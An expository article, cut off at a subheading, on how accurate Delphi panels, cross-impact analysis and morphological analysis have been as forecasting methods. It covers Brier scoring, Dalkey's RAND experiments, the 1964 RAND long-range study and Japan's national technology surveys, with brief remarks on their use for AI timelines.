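# The forecasting track record of Delphi panels, cross-impact analysis and morphological analysis, and their use for AI timelines and risk

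## What are these methods, and what would a track record look like?

The Delphi method, cross-impact analysis and morphological analysis are procedures for turning expert judgment into statements about the future. Planners use them when there are few records and no established theory to forecast from, such as to estimate when a new technology will arrive or to decide what a country should do with its bomb shelters after the Cold War. Delphi and cross-impact analysis grew out of work at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that began in 1946 by working on defence problems. An astrophysicist in California developed morphological analysis. Researchers now apply such methods to AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability) and to estimates of the harm AI might do.

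Trust in the results of these methods should depend on how earlier results compared with events. That comparison is hard to make, partly because much of what the methods produce cannot turn out wrong.

### The three methods

The Delphi method is a survey of experts in two or more rounds. Between rounds, the organisers show the panel an anonymous summary of its answers, and each expert may then revise. Dalkey's RAND paper *Delphi* (1967) lists the method's distinctive features as anonymity, feedback controlled by the organisers, and a statistical summary of the group's answers, for which the median had worked best. The organisers collect estimates by questionnaire and produce a median, a measure of how widely the experts differ, and usually a file of their arguments. Helmer's *Analysis of the Future* (1967) describes an example from a 1964 RAND study, in which experts on automation estimated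 the year when a machine would be able to understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. Some first answers were as late as 2100. The organisers sent back the median and the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers), and anyone whose new answer fell outside that range had to give a reason. The organisers then circulated the reasons and, after that, the objections to them. After four rounds, the median was 1990 and the interquartile range was 1985 to 2000.

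RAND had a practical reason for using questionnaires. In the 1950s the US Air Force regularly brought civilian experts together at the Pentagon for advice. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Gray and Hovav, 2008) reports that transcripts showed the advice was typically that of the one or two people who had dominated the session. Dalkey added, from the psychology of small groups, that success in swaying a group had no significant correlation with competence in the problem. Questionnaires kept anyone from dominating the discussion. They also suited the subject matter, since there were no data on some early questions. In one exercise, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Helmer and Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Helmer defended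 relying on opinion by arguing that planners could either wait for a social science as dependable as physics or make the most of "an admittedly unsatisfactory situation" and at least use expert judgment systematically.

Cross-impact analysis addresses a weakness of Delphi panels, which normally date or rate each event separately, as if the others made no difference to it. In 1966 Helmer and Theodore Gordon asked whether forecasts could instead rest on people's perceptions of how future events may interact. Gordon (1994) recalled in *Cross-Impact Method* that their first answer was a promotional game for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. Each card described a future event and gave its probability, a roll of a twenty-sided die decided whether the event occurred, and the back of the card showed how much the probabilities of other events then rose or fell. In the serious versions, experts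 list events, usually between 10 and 40, estimate the probability of each, and judge how each would change the likelihood of every other. A computer program then produces adjusted probabilities, or a set of scenarios in which some events happen and others do not. A later form, cross-impact balance, uses scores instead of probabilities and searches for scenarios whose parts support one another.

Morphological analysis does not use probabilities. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, promoted it from the 1940s until his death in 1974 and applied it to subjects as different as rocket engines and the law of space travel. Analysts list the main dimensions of a problem and the values each could take, then judge which pairs of values can exist together. The output is the set of combinations that contain no incompatible pairs. Ritchey (2002), in *General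 Morphological Analysis*, described a Swedish study of the national bomb-shelter programme. A policy of equal shelter quality for everyone contradicted any policy of favouring particular regions, so every combination containing both was excluded. He recommended the method for problems so entangled with politics and human choice that numerical and causal models are of little use. In a later overview, also called *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey (2022) explained that the pairwise judgments concern only whether two conditions are compatible. They give no information about what causes what, or about which remaining combination is most likely.

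### Forecasts, scenarios and agreement

These methods yield three different products, and much of the confusion about their accuracy comes from mistaking one for another. For a track record, a *forecast* is a probability or date attached to a definite event, so that someone can check it later. Delphi studies can produce both types, as can the versions of cross-impact analysis that end in probabilities.

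In Helmer's example, half the panelists gave a year within the interquartile range, 1985 to 2000, but none of them need have believed there was a 50% chance that the machine would arrive between those years. Ten experts who are each deeply unsure may still name similar years as their best guess, and the range will then be narrow. To measure the panelists' uncertainty, a study has to ask them about it directly, for example by asking for the probability that the event will have happened by 1985, by 1990 and by 2000.

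A *scenario* is a description of one way things could go. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, defines it as a plausible account built on a consistent set of assumptions, and notes that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Gray and Hovav require that a scenario be possible, plausible and internally consistent. A scenario in which a company relies on the police to deal with hackers, but its staff never report an attack, is inconsistent. None of these conditions requires a scenario to be likely. The foresight literature does not always distinguish scenarios from forecasts. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of scenario methods, counted almost all forecasting methods as scenario methods because they too produce alternative futures, and declined to argue for a narrower definition.

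A set of scenarios can be tested only if it excludes some outcomes. Suppose that six factors, each either high or low, describe the future of computer security. They allow 64 combinations. If analysts present all 64, one is certain to match the outcome, so the match is no evidence of forecasting skill. If they rule out 58 as inconsistent, the outcome could prove them wrong, so a match with one of the remaining six is evidence that they have learned something about the world. Most scenario work doesn't make such a specific claim, perhaps rightly, since its usual purpose is to help an organisation prepare for more than one future.

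The remaining product is *agreement* among experts. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave the method's purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. Accounts have since differed on how hard to push for consensus. McKiernan (2007), in *Delphi Method*, says the rounds continue until the group converges on a common opinion, whereas Dalkey wrote that there was no particular attempt to reach unanimity and that a spread of opinion on the last round was normal. In medicine, agreement is now the main purpose. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 such studies and found that 81% defined consensus as a percentage of the panel agreeing. Researchers choose that percentage, and one review included in the overview *Delphi Technique in Health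 Sciences* found thresholds from 20% to 100%.

Consensus may be a sensible goal for recommendations on how to treat a disease, since a guideline that specialists reject will have little effect, but it is weak evidence about the future. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment that compared three answer scales at a fixed consensus threshold of 75%. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, and the number of points that counted as agreement differed between scales. They also cite evidence that panellists were more likely to move towards the group when the feedback showed agreement above 75%. Some experts may go along with the majority so that the survey will end. Dalkey distinguished convergence from accuracy from the start. He could report whether the median moved towards the truth on questions with known answers, but wrote that where no answer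 was available, "all we can say is that opinions do converge".

### How to score a probability

Accuracy therefore has to be judged by comparing probabilities with what happens, not by agreement or plausibility. The simplest standard of comparison is the *base rate*, how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable past cases. If three in ten earlier projects finished on time, the base-rate forecast for the next one is 30%, and producing it takes no expertise beyond choosing the comparison. Another standard is the *simple average* of forecasts that several people make separately, without feedback or discussion. A third is a *prediction market*, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that would pay one dollar trades at 30 cents, the price can be read as a probability of about 30%, though fees, thin trading and a long wait for the payout can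 all push it away from what traders believe. The last standard is individual forecasters whose past probabilities someone has kept and scored, so that their skill can be judged from their record instead of their reputation.

Two measures help compare them. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

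Suppose three of ten events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 30% chance is off by 0.7 on the three that happen and by 0.3 on the other seven. The squares of these errors are 0.49 and 0.09, and their average over all ten events is the forecaster's score, 0.21. A panel that gives 60% to the three events and 20% to the other seven scores 0.076. A forecaster who gives every event 70% scores 0.37. The table adds a fourth forecaster, who gives every event 1%, and a cruder measure, the number of correct calls if any probability above 50% counts as "yes" and any below it as "no".

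| Stated probabilities | Correct calls | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for the three that happen, 20% for the rest | 10 of 10 | 0.076 |
| 30% for every event | 7 of 10 | 0.21 |
| 1% for every event | 7 of 10 | 0.294 |
| 70% for every event | 3 of 10 | 0.37 |

Two of these forecasters reached a respectable-sounding hit rate of 70% without distinguishing between the events at all, because most of the events did not happen. The hit rate also hides a large difference between the two forecasters, since one thought some of the events might occur and the other had all but ruled them out.

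There is a short formula behind the last three rows. If a share *p* of the events happens and the forecaster says *q* every time, the Brier score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is the penalty for bad calibration, and it vanishes when *q* equals *p*. The second is what remains for a forecaster who knows the base rate and nothing else, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Only by giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not can anyone get below it. The panel did this, and its score is 64% lower than the base-rate forecaster's. Oddly enough, its calibration was worse. Everything it rated at 60% happened and nothing it rated at 20% did, so it should have been bolder, while the forecaster who said 30% throughout was perfectly calibrated and had no insight into any single case. (Ten events are far too few to establish either fact about a real panel.)

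The same formula explains why a Brier score means little on its own. If only 3% of events happen, forecasting the base rate every time scores about 0.03, so a panel that scores 0.05 has done worse than that simple forecast. If half of them happen, 0.15 would be impressive. The *realization rate*, the most natural measure for old technology surveys, is the share of listed developments that later judges consider to have happened, fully or partly. It calls for similar caution, because a high rate may reflect foresight, a list of safe predictions, or lenient judges.

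### Four tests for a track record

The evidence on each method must meet four conditions to count as a track record, and most of it meets only some.

The questions must have *resolved*, meaning that the deadline has passed and people with no stake in the forecast can say what happened. Whether they can say depends heavily on the wording. Helmer's panel took "comprehend" in a strictly behavioural sense, as the ability to respond to printed questions, possibly with diagrams. That makes the forecast easier to judge, but it leaves open which test would count and whether a machine built only for such tests would qualify. Scoring a survey before its deadlines can also favour forecasters who expected change, because a question can settle early only if the event happens. Someone who scores a thirty-year survey after ten years and counts only the settled questions will see mostly successes for those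 forecasters.

A track record needs a *fair comparison* with another method, applied to the same questions at the same time and with the same information. The forecaster who said 30% throughout is a fair comparison only if that figure came from earlier cases, because the ten outcomes weren't known when the forecasts were made. For a Delphi panel, the most informative comparison is often the simple average of the same experts' first answers, because any difference is then due to the later rounds.

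The list of forecasts must be complete, including the failures. This is difficult for Delphi because, as McKiernan notes, many of its uses are confidential to the client and transparent reporting is scarce. If organisations publish only the panels that did well, even a method with no merit will have some impressive case histories.

The forecasts must also have a time horizon similar to that of the question at hand. Dalkey's checkable material was short-range economic predictions and almanac facts, such as the number of telephones in Uganda. That number already exists, and a panellist who has never seen it still knows something about Uganda and about telephones. With a technology thirty years off, the experts may all lack the same knowledge because nobody has it yet, and exchanging questionnaires won't supply it. Good results on almanac questions are therefore some evidence that a procedure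 pools knowledge well, but much weaker evidence that its long-range forecasts are accurate.

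## Does a Delphi panel beat a simple average or a meeting?

The cheapest alternative to a full Delphi process is to take the median of the panel's first-round answers. Later rounds take time and money, and some panellists drop out along the way. The extra rounds are worth running only if they bring the group's answer closer to the truth than that median, or closer than the same people would have come in a meeting.

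### What happens between rounds

Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, describe Delphi as shifting much of the effort of communication from the panel to the small team that runs the survey. The team either supplies the list of items from the start or compiles it for the second questionnaire from replies to an open-ended first one. The panel then follows the same cycle of summary, revision and written reasons as in Helmer's IQ-test example. The team usually repeats the cycle until the answers no longer change much, according to OBrien (1978) in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*.

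The organisers stop the rounds when opinions settle, which may happen because the panellists have pooled everything they know or because they are tired of the questionnaire. Whether the rounds have helped depends on who moved. Some panellists change their answers after seeing the summary (swingers) and others keep theirs (holdouts). If the holdouts started closer to the truth and the swingers move towards the group average, that average shifts towards the holdouts and improves. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the people who know less will move further towards the truth, because the organisers don't know who is right. They give the one expert who has seen the relevant evidence the same invitation to reconsider as someone who guessed.

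Another difficulty is that most Delphi studies report the median, which stays the same if all the panellists move towards it and none crosses it.

A small example shows both problems. Five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Their first answers are 20, 40, 50, 90 and 120, and the last two come from the people who know the subject. The table gives four possible second rounds.

| Second round | Answers | Median | Mean | Range |
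|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change from the first | 20, 40, 50, 90, 120 | 50 | 64 | 100 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the median | 35, 45, 50, 70, 85 | 50 | 57 | 50 |
| The two lowest move to the median | 50, 50, 50, 90, 120 | 50 | 72 | 70 |
| The two highest move to the median | 20, 40, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 42 | 30 |
| The three lowest move past the median | 60, 70, 80, 90, 120 | 80 | 84 | 60 |

The top row is the starting point. When everyone moves halfway, the panel's disagreement falls by half, but its median doesn't improve and its mean gets worse. The panel with the narrowest range has the worst mean, because the two people who knew the subject gave way to the others. The median improves only in the bottom row, where the three lowest panellists move past the figure the organisers had shown them. Conformity can't explain that move, so they must have found an argument persuasive or reconsidered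 what they already knew.

### Dalkey's experiments

In 1968, RAND tested whether this happens. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports a series of experiments in which paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, answered almanac questions, such as how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. A typical session had 20 questions. Between rounds, the students saw the group's median and interquartile range. They could not look anything up, so any improvement had to come from information already in the group.

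Simple pooling improved accuracy a great deal before any feedback. Individual answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. When Dalkey drew artificial groups of different sizes from the answers, the error of the median fell steadily as the groups grew to 29 members, the largest size he used. The second round therefore had to improve on a median that already had much of the benefit of a group.

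Feedback then improved the median on 89 questions, left it unchanged on 80 and made it worse on 51, so 64% of the medians that changed got better. Chance alone would rarely produce a split that uneven, and losses did not outnumber gains in any of the eleven groups. Still, Dalkey described the overall improvement as small. A change was more likely to do harm where the first median was already very accurate, and he suggested that skipping the second round might be better for such questions if organisers could identify them.

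Rethinking without feedback did not help. When one group answered again after 24 hours without seeing the first results, nine medians improved and nine got worse. In another group, which waited half an hour, four improved and seven got worse. In a parallel group that did see the median and interquartile range, eight improved and five got worse. That is a modest advantage on 20 questions, but it is consistent with the larger total. In one experiment, students whose answers lay outside the interquartile range also had to explain them, and the organisers circulated the explanations. Surprisingly, this group did no better than one that saw only the statistics. Dalkey warned that the explanations were just more opinion, and that hard information might have had a different effect.

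The experiments also show why the second round helps. The holdouts were more accurate than the swingers on the first round, as the argument for revision requires. Convergence on the group's mean explained only part of the improvement. Among students equally far from the median, those whose answers were far from the truth moved more than those whose answers were nearly right. Dalkey compared this to two forces, a strong pull from the median and a weaker one from the true answer. He could not explain how the second one worked, but said that students seemed to draw on some information that their first answers had not reflected.

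Because the median had the stronger influence, agreement grew faster than accuracy. In the first round, questions with a wider spread of answers had larger errors on average, so the spread roughly indicated how far to trust the median. After feedback, the spread narrowed but the errors did not shrink as much, so a given spread now went with a larger error. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. To judge how reliable a panel's answer is, an organiser would do better to look at the disagreement in the first round than at the consensus in the last.

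Even the first-round spread understates what the panellists don't know. In two experiments, Dalkey asked students for three figures instead of a single best guess: the values that the truth had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. He built a rough probability distribution from each student's answers and added the distributions together. The combined distribution was on average three times as wide as the spread of single best guesses. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) describes a probabilistic version of Delphi in which each expert gives three such figures and the lowest and highest plausible values, then revises them after seeing the others' anonymous answers. The usual last step is to average the experts' distributions with equal weights, but the paper argues that it is unclear whose beliefs the result represents.

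Dalkey had less evidence on meetings. Ten graduate students worked in two groups of five, and each group answered half of the 20 questions by questionnaire and half in discussion. The discussions were fairly disciplined, with a randomly chosen leader, a list of what the group knew, and several routes to an answer. The questionnaire answers were closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion answers on seven. If the two procedures were equally good, the questionnaires would still win at least 13 of 20 about 13% of the time, so this result is weak on its own. In a second experiment, 23 people answered first alone, then after feedback, then after discussion in groups of two or three. Feedback improved eight medians and worsened four, while discussion improved nine and worsened eight.

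Dalkey cites a better test of forecasting from outside RAND, a study by Campbell in which graduate students, some with business experience, made short-range forecasts of 16 economic indices. Some students used Delphi, and the rest used any method they liked. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 indices and the others on two. Campbell then brought the teams together to discuss some of the indices. The discussion made most of the Delphi teams' answers worse but improved most of the other teams' answers, so talking evidently does some good for people who haven't yet pooled what they know.

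### Sackman's attack and Helmer's reply

Hundreds of Delphi studies had been published by the early 1970s, but very few had checked their answers against anything. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a RAND report for the US Air Force, examined about 150 studies and related publications and judged the method by professional standards for questionnaires and experiments with human subjects. He found vague questions, snap judgments on complex issues, no consistent definition of an expert, and "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He also considered forecasts suspect unless the questions were linked to outcomes that others could verify. He recommended that governments, companies and other institutions drop conventional Delphi until experiments had established its principles and methods.

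According to OBrien, Helmer called Sackman's critique a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception, and a journal devoted a whole issue to responses. But Helmer also accepted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified and listed questions that needed research. Another forecaster, Twiss, thought that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support, though he added that publication by RAND had given them some credibility. After reviewing the evidence, OBrien concluded that Delphi's validity had still not been established after 25 years.

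Some of Sackman's standards fit Delphi badly. Sampling rules matter when a survey is supposed to measure what a population thinks. But if a Delphi panel regularly estimates the next year's steel production accurately, it hardly matters that its members are unrepresentative of steel experts. Sackman also went further than his evidence allowed. He did not compare Delphi with rival forecasting techniques, and he wrote that he had suggested, not proven, that most Delphi results were unreliable. Dalkey's experiments had already shown some gain in accuracy on questions with known answers.

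Two of Sackman's criticisms were better supported, though. In Dalkey's own data, suggestion from the group had a stronger effect on answers than the truth did. There was also little evidence that the experts in expert panels contributed much. OBrien describes a study in which Rescher asked 58 senior scientists and science administrators how technology would change American values. Welty put the same questions to 192 engineering students and later to 43 sociology students, and neither group's judgments differed significantly from the panel's. The panel's credentials alone therefore couldn't justify its results, though the panel wasn't necessarily wrong, since the students may have shared its insights or its errors. The only adequate answer to Sackman was to compare Delphi with other methods on questions whose answers were known.

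### Counting the comparisons

Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experimental literature in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi beat the average of separate estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. It had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

The first of these results is the most impressive. If each study that had a winner had been a fair coin toss, Delphi would have won at least 12 out of 14 less than 1% of the time. The record against meetings is weaker than it looks, because coin tosses would give Delphi at least five wins in six about 11% of the time. Both calculations assume that the studies were independent and that researchers published failures as readily as successes, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than these percentages suggest.

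The main structured alternative to Delphi is the nominal group technique, in which people write down their ideas and estimates separately, discuss them under a set procedure and then give final estimates in private. The blog post *the delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), which summarises the review, reports that nominal groups were more accurate in two studies, Delphi was more accurate in one, and three found no notable difference. This count is secondhand, but it agrees with the review's own conclusion. The results suggest that much of the benefit comes from having people think separately and then exchange information in an orderly way, and that Delphi's anonymity and repeated questionnaires are only one way to arrange this.

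A count of wins doesn't measure their size. If Delphi reduced the error by 1% in 12 studies and increased it by 30% in two, its record would still be 12 to two. Dalkey's results suggest that Delphi typically improves accuracy only modestly, which may not justify weeks of extra questionnaires.

The count also covers a version of Delphi that few organisations would commission. Rowe and Wright stressed that the typical laboratory study differed from the original idea, especially in the panel's expertise and the feedback it received. Many panellists were students answering factual questions, and the feedback was often little more than an average or a median. Armstrong's introduction to the review, *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, adds that there are few validation studies and that these often fail to describe the relevant conditions. This makes it hard to find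 studies that resemble, say, a panel of twelve energy specialists who exchange full written arguments.

This could bias the result in either direction. Rowe and Wright saw reasons to think that a Delphi run to the ideal specification would do better than the laboratory versions. That seems plausible where panellists hold different relevant information, which students guessing at almanac facts mostly do not. But the pull towards the truth that Dalkey measured on almanac questions may be much weaker for an event thirty years away, while the pull towards the median would presumably be just as strong. Brockhoff raised a related doubt in the 1970s in *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion*. Answers to almanac and forecasting questions were known to follow the same general type of distribution, but nobody had investigated whether the distributions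 differed in other ways.

The review has nevertheless been influential in discussions of AI. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) relies on it in proposing Delphi to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Before releasing a model, for example, a company could ask a panel how likely the release was to provoke particular actions by competitors. The paper limits its claim about accuracy to known quantities and near-term forecasts, and warns against taking the results at face value. Within that limit, its example is reasonable, because a competitor's response within a few months is closer to Campbell's economic indices than to a forecast for 2060, and the company would soon find out whether the panel had been right.

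### Later experiments and a famous success

A later laboratory test, reported in Graefe's *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, found even less difference between the methods. Its 227 participants worked in 11 groups per method, with about five people to a group, and answered ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. Delphi was as accurate as face-to-face meetings on eight questions and more accurate on two, but over all ten questions there was no statistically significant difference among the four methods. No participant held a piece of the answer that the others lacked, so exchanging information could help little, and the result is better evidence about that kind of task than about panels of specialists.

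In a later review, *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, Wright and Rowe concluded that changing one's mind after group deliberation is most likely to be appropriate when the members differ from one another and the group protects minority opinion. Delphi's anonymity may offer some protection, but its feedback works against this by showing dissenters how far they are from everyone else.

One recent adaptation meets the first condition only nominally. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a Delphi panel of 50 simulated experts, copies of OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini that play 40 roles such as macroeconomist or regulatory policy analyst. The paper credits this diversity with making the forecasts more accurate. Different roles may well draw out different considerations, and such a panel costs little to run and has no dropouts. But all 50 copies have the same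 training, so they all lack any fact missing from it, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people who learned different things.

Business writing on Delphi often cites a success and skips the experiments. The best-known success is Basu and Schroeder's 1977 account of sales forecasting at the manufacturer American Hoist & Derrick, where the Delphi forecasts were off by only 3 to 4%. Whether that is a good result depends on how hard the sales were to predict. OBrien cites expert forecasts of US gross national product from 1953 to 1963, which had an average error of $10 billion, or about 2%. Simply assuming that each year's increase would equal the last one would have given an error of $12 billion, so getting within about 2% took little expertise.

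To judge whether Delphi made the sales forecasts accurate, one would want to compare their error with that of the same managers' first-round average and of a simple extrapolation for the same years. A much larger error under the company's earlier methods would not be enough evidence, since those years may have been harder to forecast or the managers may have taken more care when they used Delphi. The case shows that a Delphi panel can produce accurate sales forecasts, but it covers one company over a short period, and people cite it because it went well.

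### What repetition does in a real panel

Laboratory studies use small groups and short sessions, whereas Japan's government has used Delphi since 1971 for national technology surveys with thousands of respondents. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, examined what the second round changed in the 2014 survey. The survey covered 932 possible developments in eight fields, from medicine to space. For each one, respondents said whether and when it would become technically possible somewhere in the world, and when it would come into use in Japanese society. The first round drew 4,309 respondents, and 1,933 of them answered again a month later.

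Repetition had almost no effect on ratings of importance or uncertainty. It had a limited effect on opinions about whether a development would happen, where the main shift was from "don't know" to "will happen". The dates changed more. According to the study's summary, about a fifth of the topics moved two or three years later, and about half ended with a narrower range of dates.

Some of that change came from people dropping out rather than changing their minds. Fewer than half of the first-round respondents returned, compared with more than 80% in the earlier surveys. Yokoo and Koshiba therefore also compared the two rounds using only the people who took part in both. The table shows the share of topics that shifted by more than one year.

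| Date and respondents compared | Median later | Median earlier | Range narrower | Range wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technically possible, everyone | 22% | 6% | 41% | 9% |
| Technically possible, same people | 16% | 8% | 38% | 6% |
| In use in Japan, everyone | 25% | 6% | 57% | 9% |
| In use in Japan, same people | 17% | 10% | 48% | 9% |

Among people who answered both rounds, the drift towards later dates is smaller and the narrowing is nearly as common. The drift is smaller because, in the first round, those who later returned tended to give later dates than those who dropped out, so the panel as a whole looked more cautious after the dropouts left. The two groups' median dates for technical feasibility differed by more than a year on about half of the topics, while the medians of the full survey's two rounds differed by that much on 28%. Some of this is probably chance, since each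 group had only about 30 respondents per topic, and the difference was statistically significant on only about a tenth of the topics. Even so, when a study loses half its panel, a change in the median between rounds cannot simply be attributed to learning.

About 85% of individual dates for technical feasibility stayed the same, 11% moved closer to the most common answer and 5% moved away from it. Respondents also seem to have favored round numbers. Those who gave up 2020 as their date chose 2025 most often, and the interquartile ranges of the second round clustered at exactly five years. Some of the apparent agreement may therefore come from a habit of thinking in five-year steps.

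In 2016 it was too early to tell whether the later dates were more accurate, because most of them were still years away. Yokoo and Koshiba note that about two-thirds of the topics in the first five Japanese surveys eventually came about, but that figure cannot show whether the second round improved on the first. The organisers of the tenth survey had already decided to base their main analysis on the first-round answers, to keep the full range of opinion. They had in mind a survey conducted a few months before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986. Some respondents had written comments suggesting that such materials might arrive early, but the combined results did not reflect those comments.

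## How accurate have long-range Delphi forecasts been?

Researchers could score the laboratory experiments within hours and Campbell's economic forecasts within months. A thirty-year forecast can't be scored until thirty years have passed, and someone then has to go through the old survey and decide, item by item, what happened. Few people have done this, and they have looked mainly at a 1964 RAND study, Japan's national surveys, and a few panels on narrower subjects.

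### The 1964 RAND study

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked six panels about the next fifty years. The panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war and future weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14 or 15 people replied each time.

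The panels supplied their own items. Members of the science panel, for example, named inventions they considered both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and Gordon and Helmer reduced the replies to 49 items. The panellists then estimated the probability that each item would happen in each of a series of periods. Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to work out the year by which each person gave the item a 50% chance of happening, and took the median as the panel's date. Some dates moved a long way between rounds. The median for the widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the item and the panel's membership had changed, so they could not say what caused the shift.

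Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the results were reliable, and described their work as mapping out possible futures rather than predicting a single one. But readers can still compare the dates with what happened. The table shows seven items with fairly clear outcomes from their list of developments with possible military uses.

| Development | Median date | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
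|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Intelsat's satellites covered the globe in 1969 |
| Effective fertility control by a pill or other simple means | 1970 | 1970–1983 | The pill had been on sale in the US since 1960 |
| New synthetic materials for ultra-light construction | 1971 | 1970–1978 | Carbon-fibre composites came into use around 1970 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No fusion power station yet |
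| Affordable control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not achieved |
| General immunization against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not achieved |
| Commercial ballistic transport around the globe | 2000 | 1985–never | Not in service |

The three forecasts for 1971 or earlier were about right, and the four for 1986 or later were wrong. The accurate forecasts didn't take much foresight, since engineers were already launching communications satellites and one of the inventions was already on sale. For fusion, weather control and immunization, three-quarters of the panellists gave a date no later than 2000.

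The space panel agreed closely about the next fifteen years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the space programme's firm timetable. Its members expected a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and people on Mars by 2000. They knew the plans well, but the plans depended on budgets that governments later cut. The members agreed because they relied on the same information, so their agreement did not protect the forecasts from errors in it.

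The panel's population forecast for 2000 was less accurate than a simple extrapolation would have been. Its median forecasts were 4.3 billion people in 1984, 5.1 billion in 2000 and about 8 billion in 2100. The actual population was about 4.8 billion in 1984 and 6.1 billion in 2000, and it passed 8 billion in 2022. Gordon and Helmer noted at the time that the panel's curve was well below a straightforward extrapolation of past growth. Growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have taken the 1963 population of 3.1 billion to about 6.4 billion in 2000. That is 0.3 billion too high, while the panel's forecast was 1 billion too low. But the same calculation gives an absurd 47 billion for 2100. The panel was right that growth would slow, but it expected this to happen far too early.

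The automation panel was good at predicting what computers would be used for. It foresaw direct links from shops to banks to check credit and record transactions, automated searches of legal information, and the use of computers in tax collection. It did worse on machine intelligence. The panel expected automatic translation with correct grammar by 1984 and a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test by 1990. Fluent machine translation arrived in the late 2010s, and general-purpose systems that could take a printed test with diagrams arrived in the 2020s, so both forecasts were about thirty years too early. The panel also wrongly expected the IQ machine to arrive before people could receive newspapers and magazines electronically at home, which many could do by the mid-1990s.

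*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), a short RAND retrospective, counts automated translation, artificial organs and oral contraception among the many predictions that came true. Automated translation did arrive, but not by 1984. If reviewers ignore the dates, a forecast can never be conclusively wrong, which makes panels that predict many developments look more accurate than they are.

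The panel on war gave probabilities instead of dates. In January 1964, its median estimate was a 10% chance of another major war within ten years and about 20% within 25 years. No such war occurred, but that was the more likely outcome whether the true chance was 2%, 20% or 40%, so the forecast remains practically untested.

### Japan's national surveys

The Japanese surveys provide a much larger record. The organisers repeat them roughly every five years, each time looking about thirty years ahead. The first five surveys, published between 1971 and 1992, each contained 644 to 1,149 topics and drew 1,316 to 2,482 responses. In 2009, twelve expert panels assessed these topics for the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), the government body that now runs the surveys, and classed each as fully realized, partially realized or not realized. Yokoo (2011) reported in *Have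 Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that about 70% of the topics had been at least partially realized.

Most of those successes were partial. Japan's Institute for Future Engineering has published the breakdown about twenty years after each survey, in its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*.

| Survey | Topics | Year of assessment | Fully realized | Partially realized | Not realized |
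|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Weighted by the number of topics, these figures average about 18% fully realized, 53% partially realized and 29% not realized. A reader could fairly report the success rate as 18% or 71%, depending on whether they count the partially realized topics. The assessors called a topic partially realized if some of its contents had come about, or if it had come about from some points of view but not all.

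The assessors seem to have applied the label "partially realized" generously. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that they judged partially realized more than five years ahead of the forecast. One was that people's combined efforts would help to balance the earth's heat budget, though the planet was still gaining heat in 2009. Another was that scientists would clarify the mechanism of ageing and apply the knowledge to anti-ageing therapy. A third was AI technology that mimics the brain's thought process, which the experts of 1992 had expected in 2017. For topics this broad, "partially realized" may mean little more than that people were working on them and had some results.

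Some partially realized topics are fully realized later. According to Yokoo, the share of fully realized topics grows as a survey ages, while the share of failures stays at about 30%. The failures are mostly developments that could not be achieved within a few decades or that people no longer wanted.

#### Did the experts get worse?

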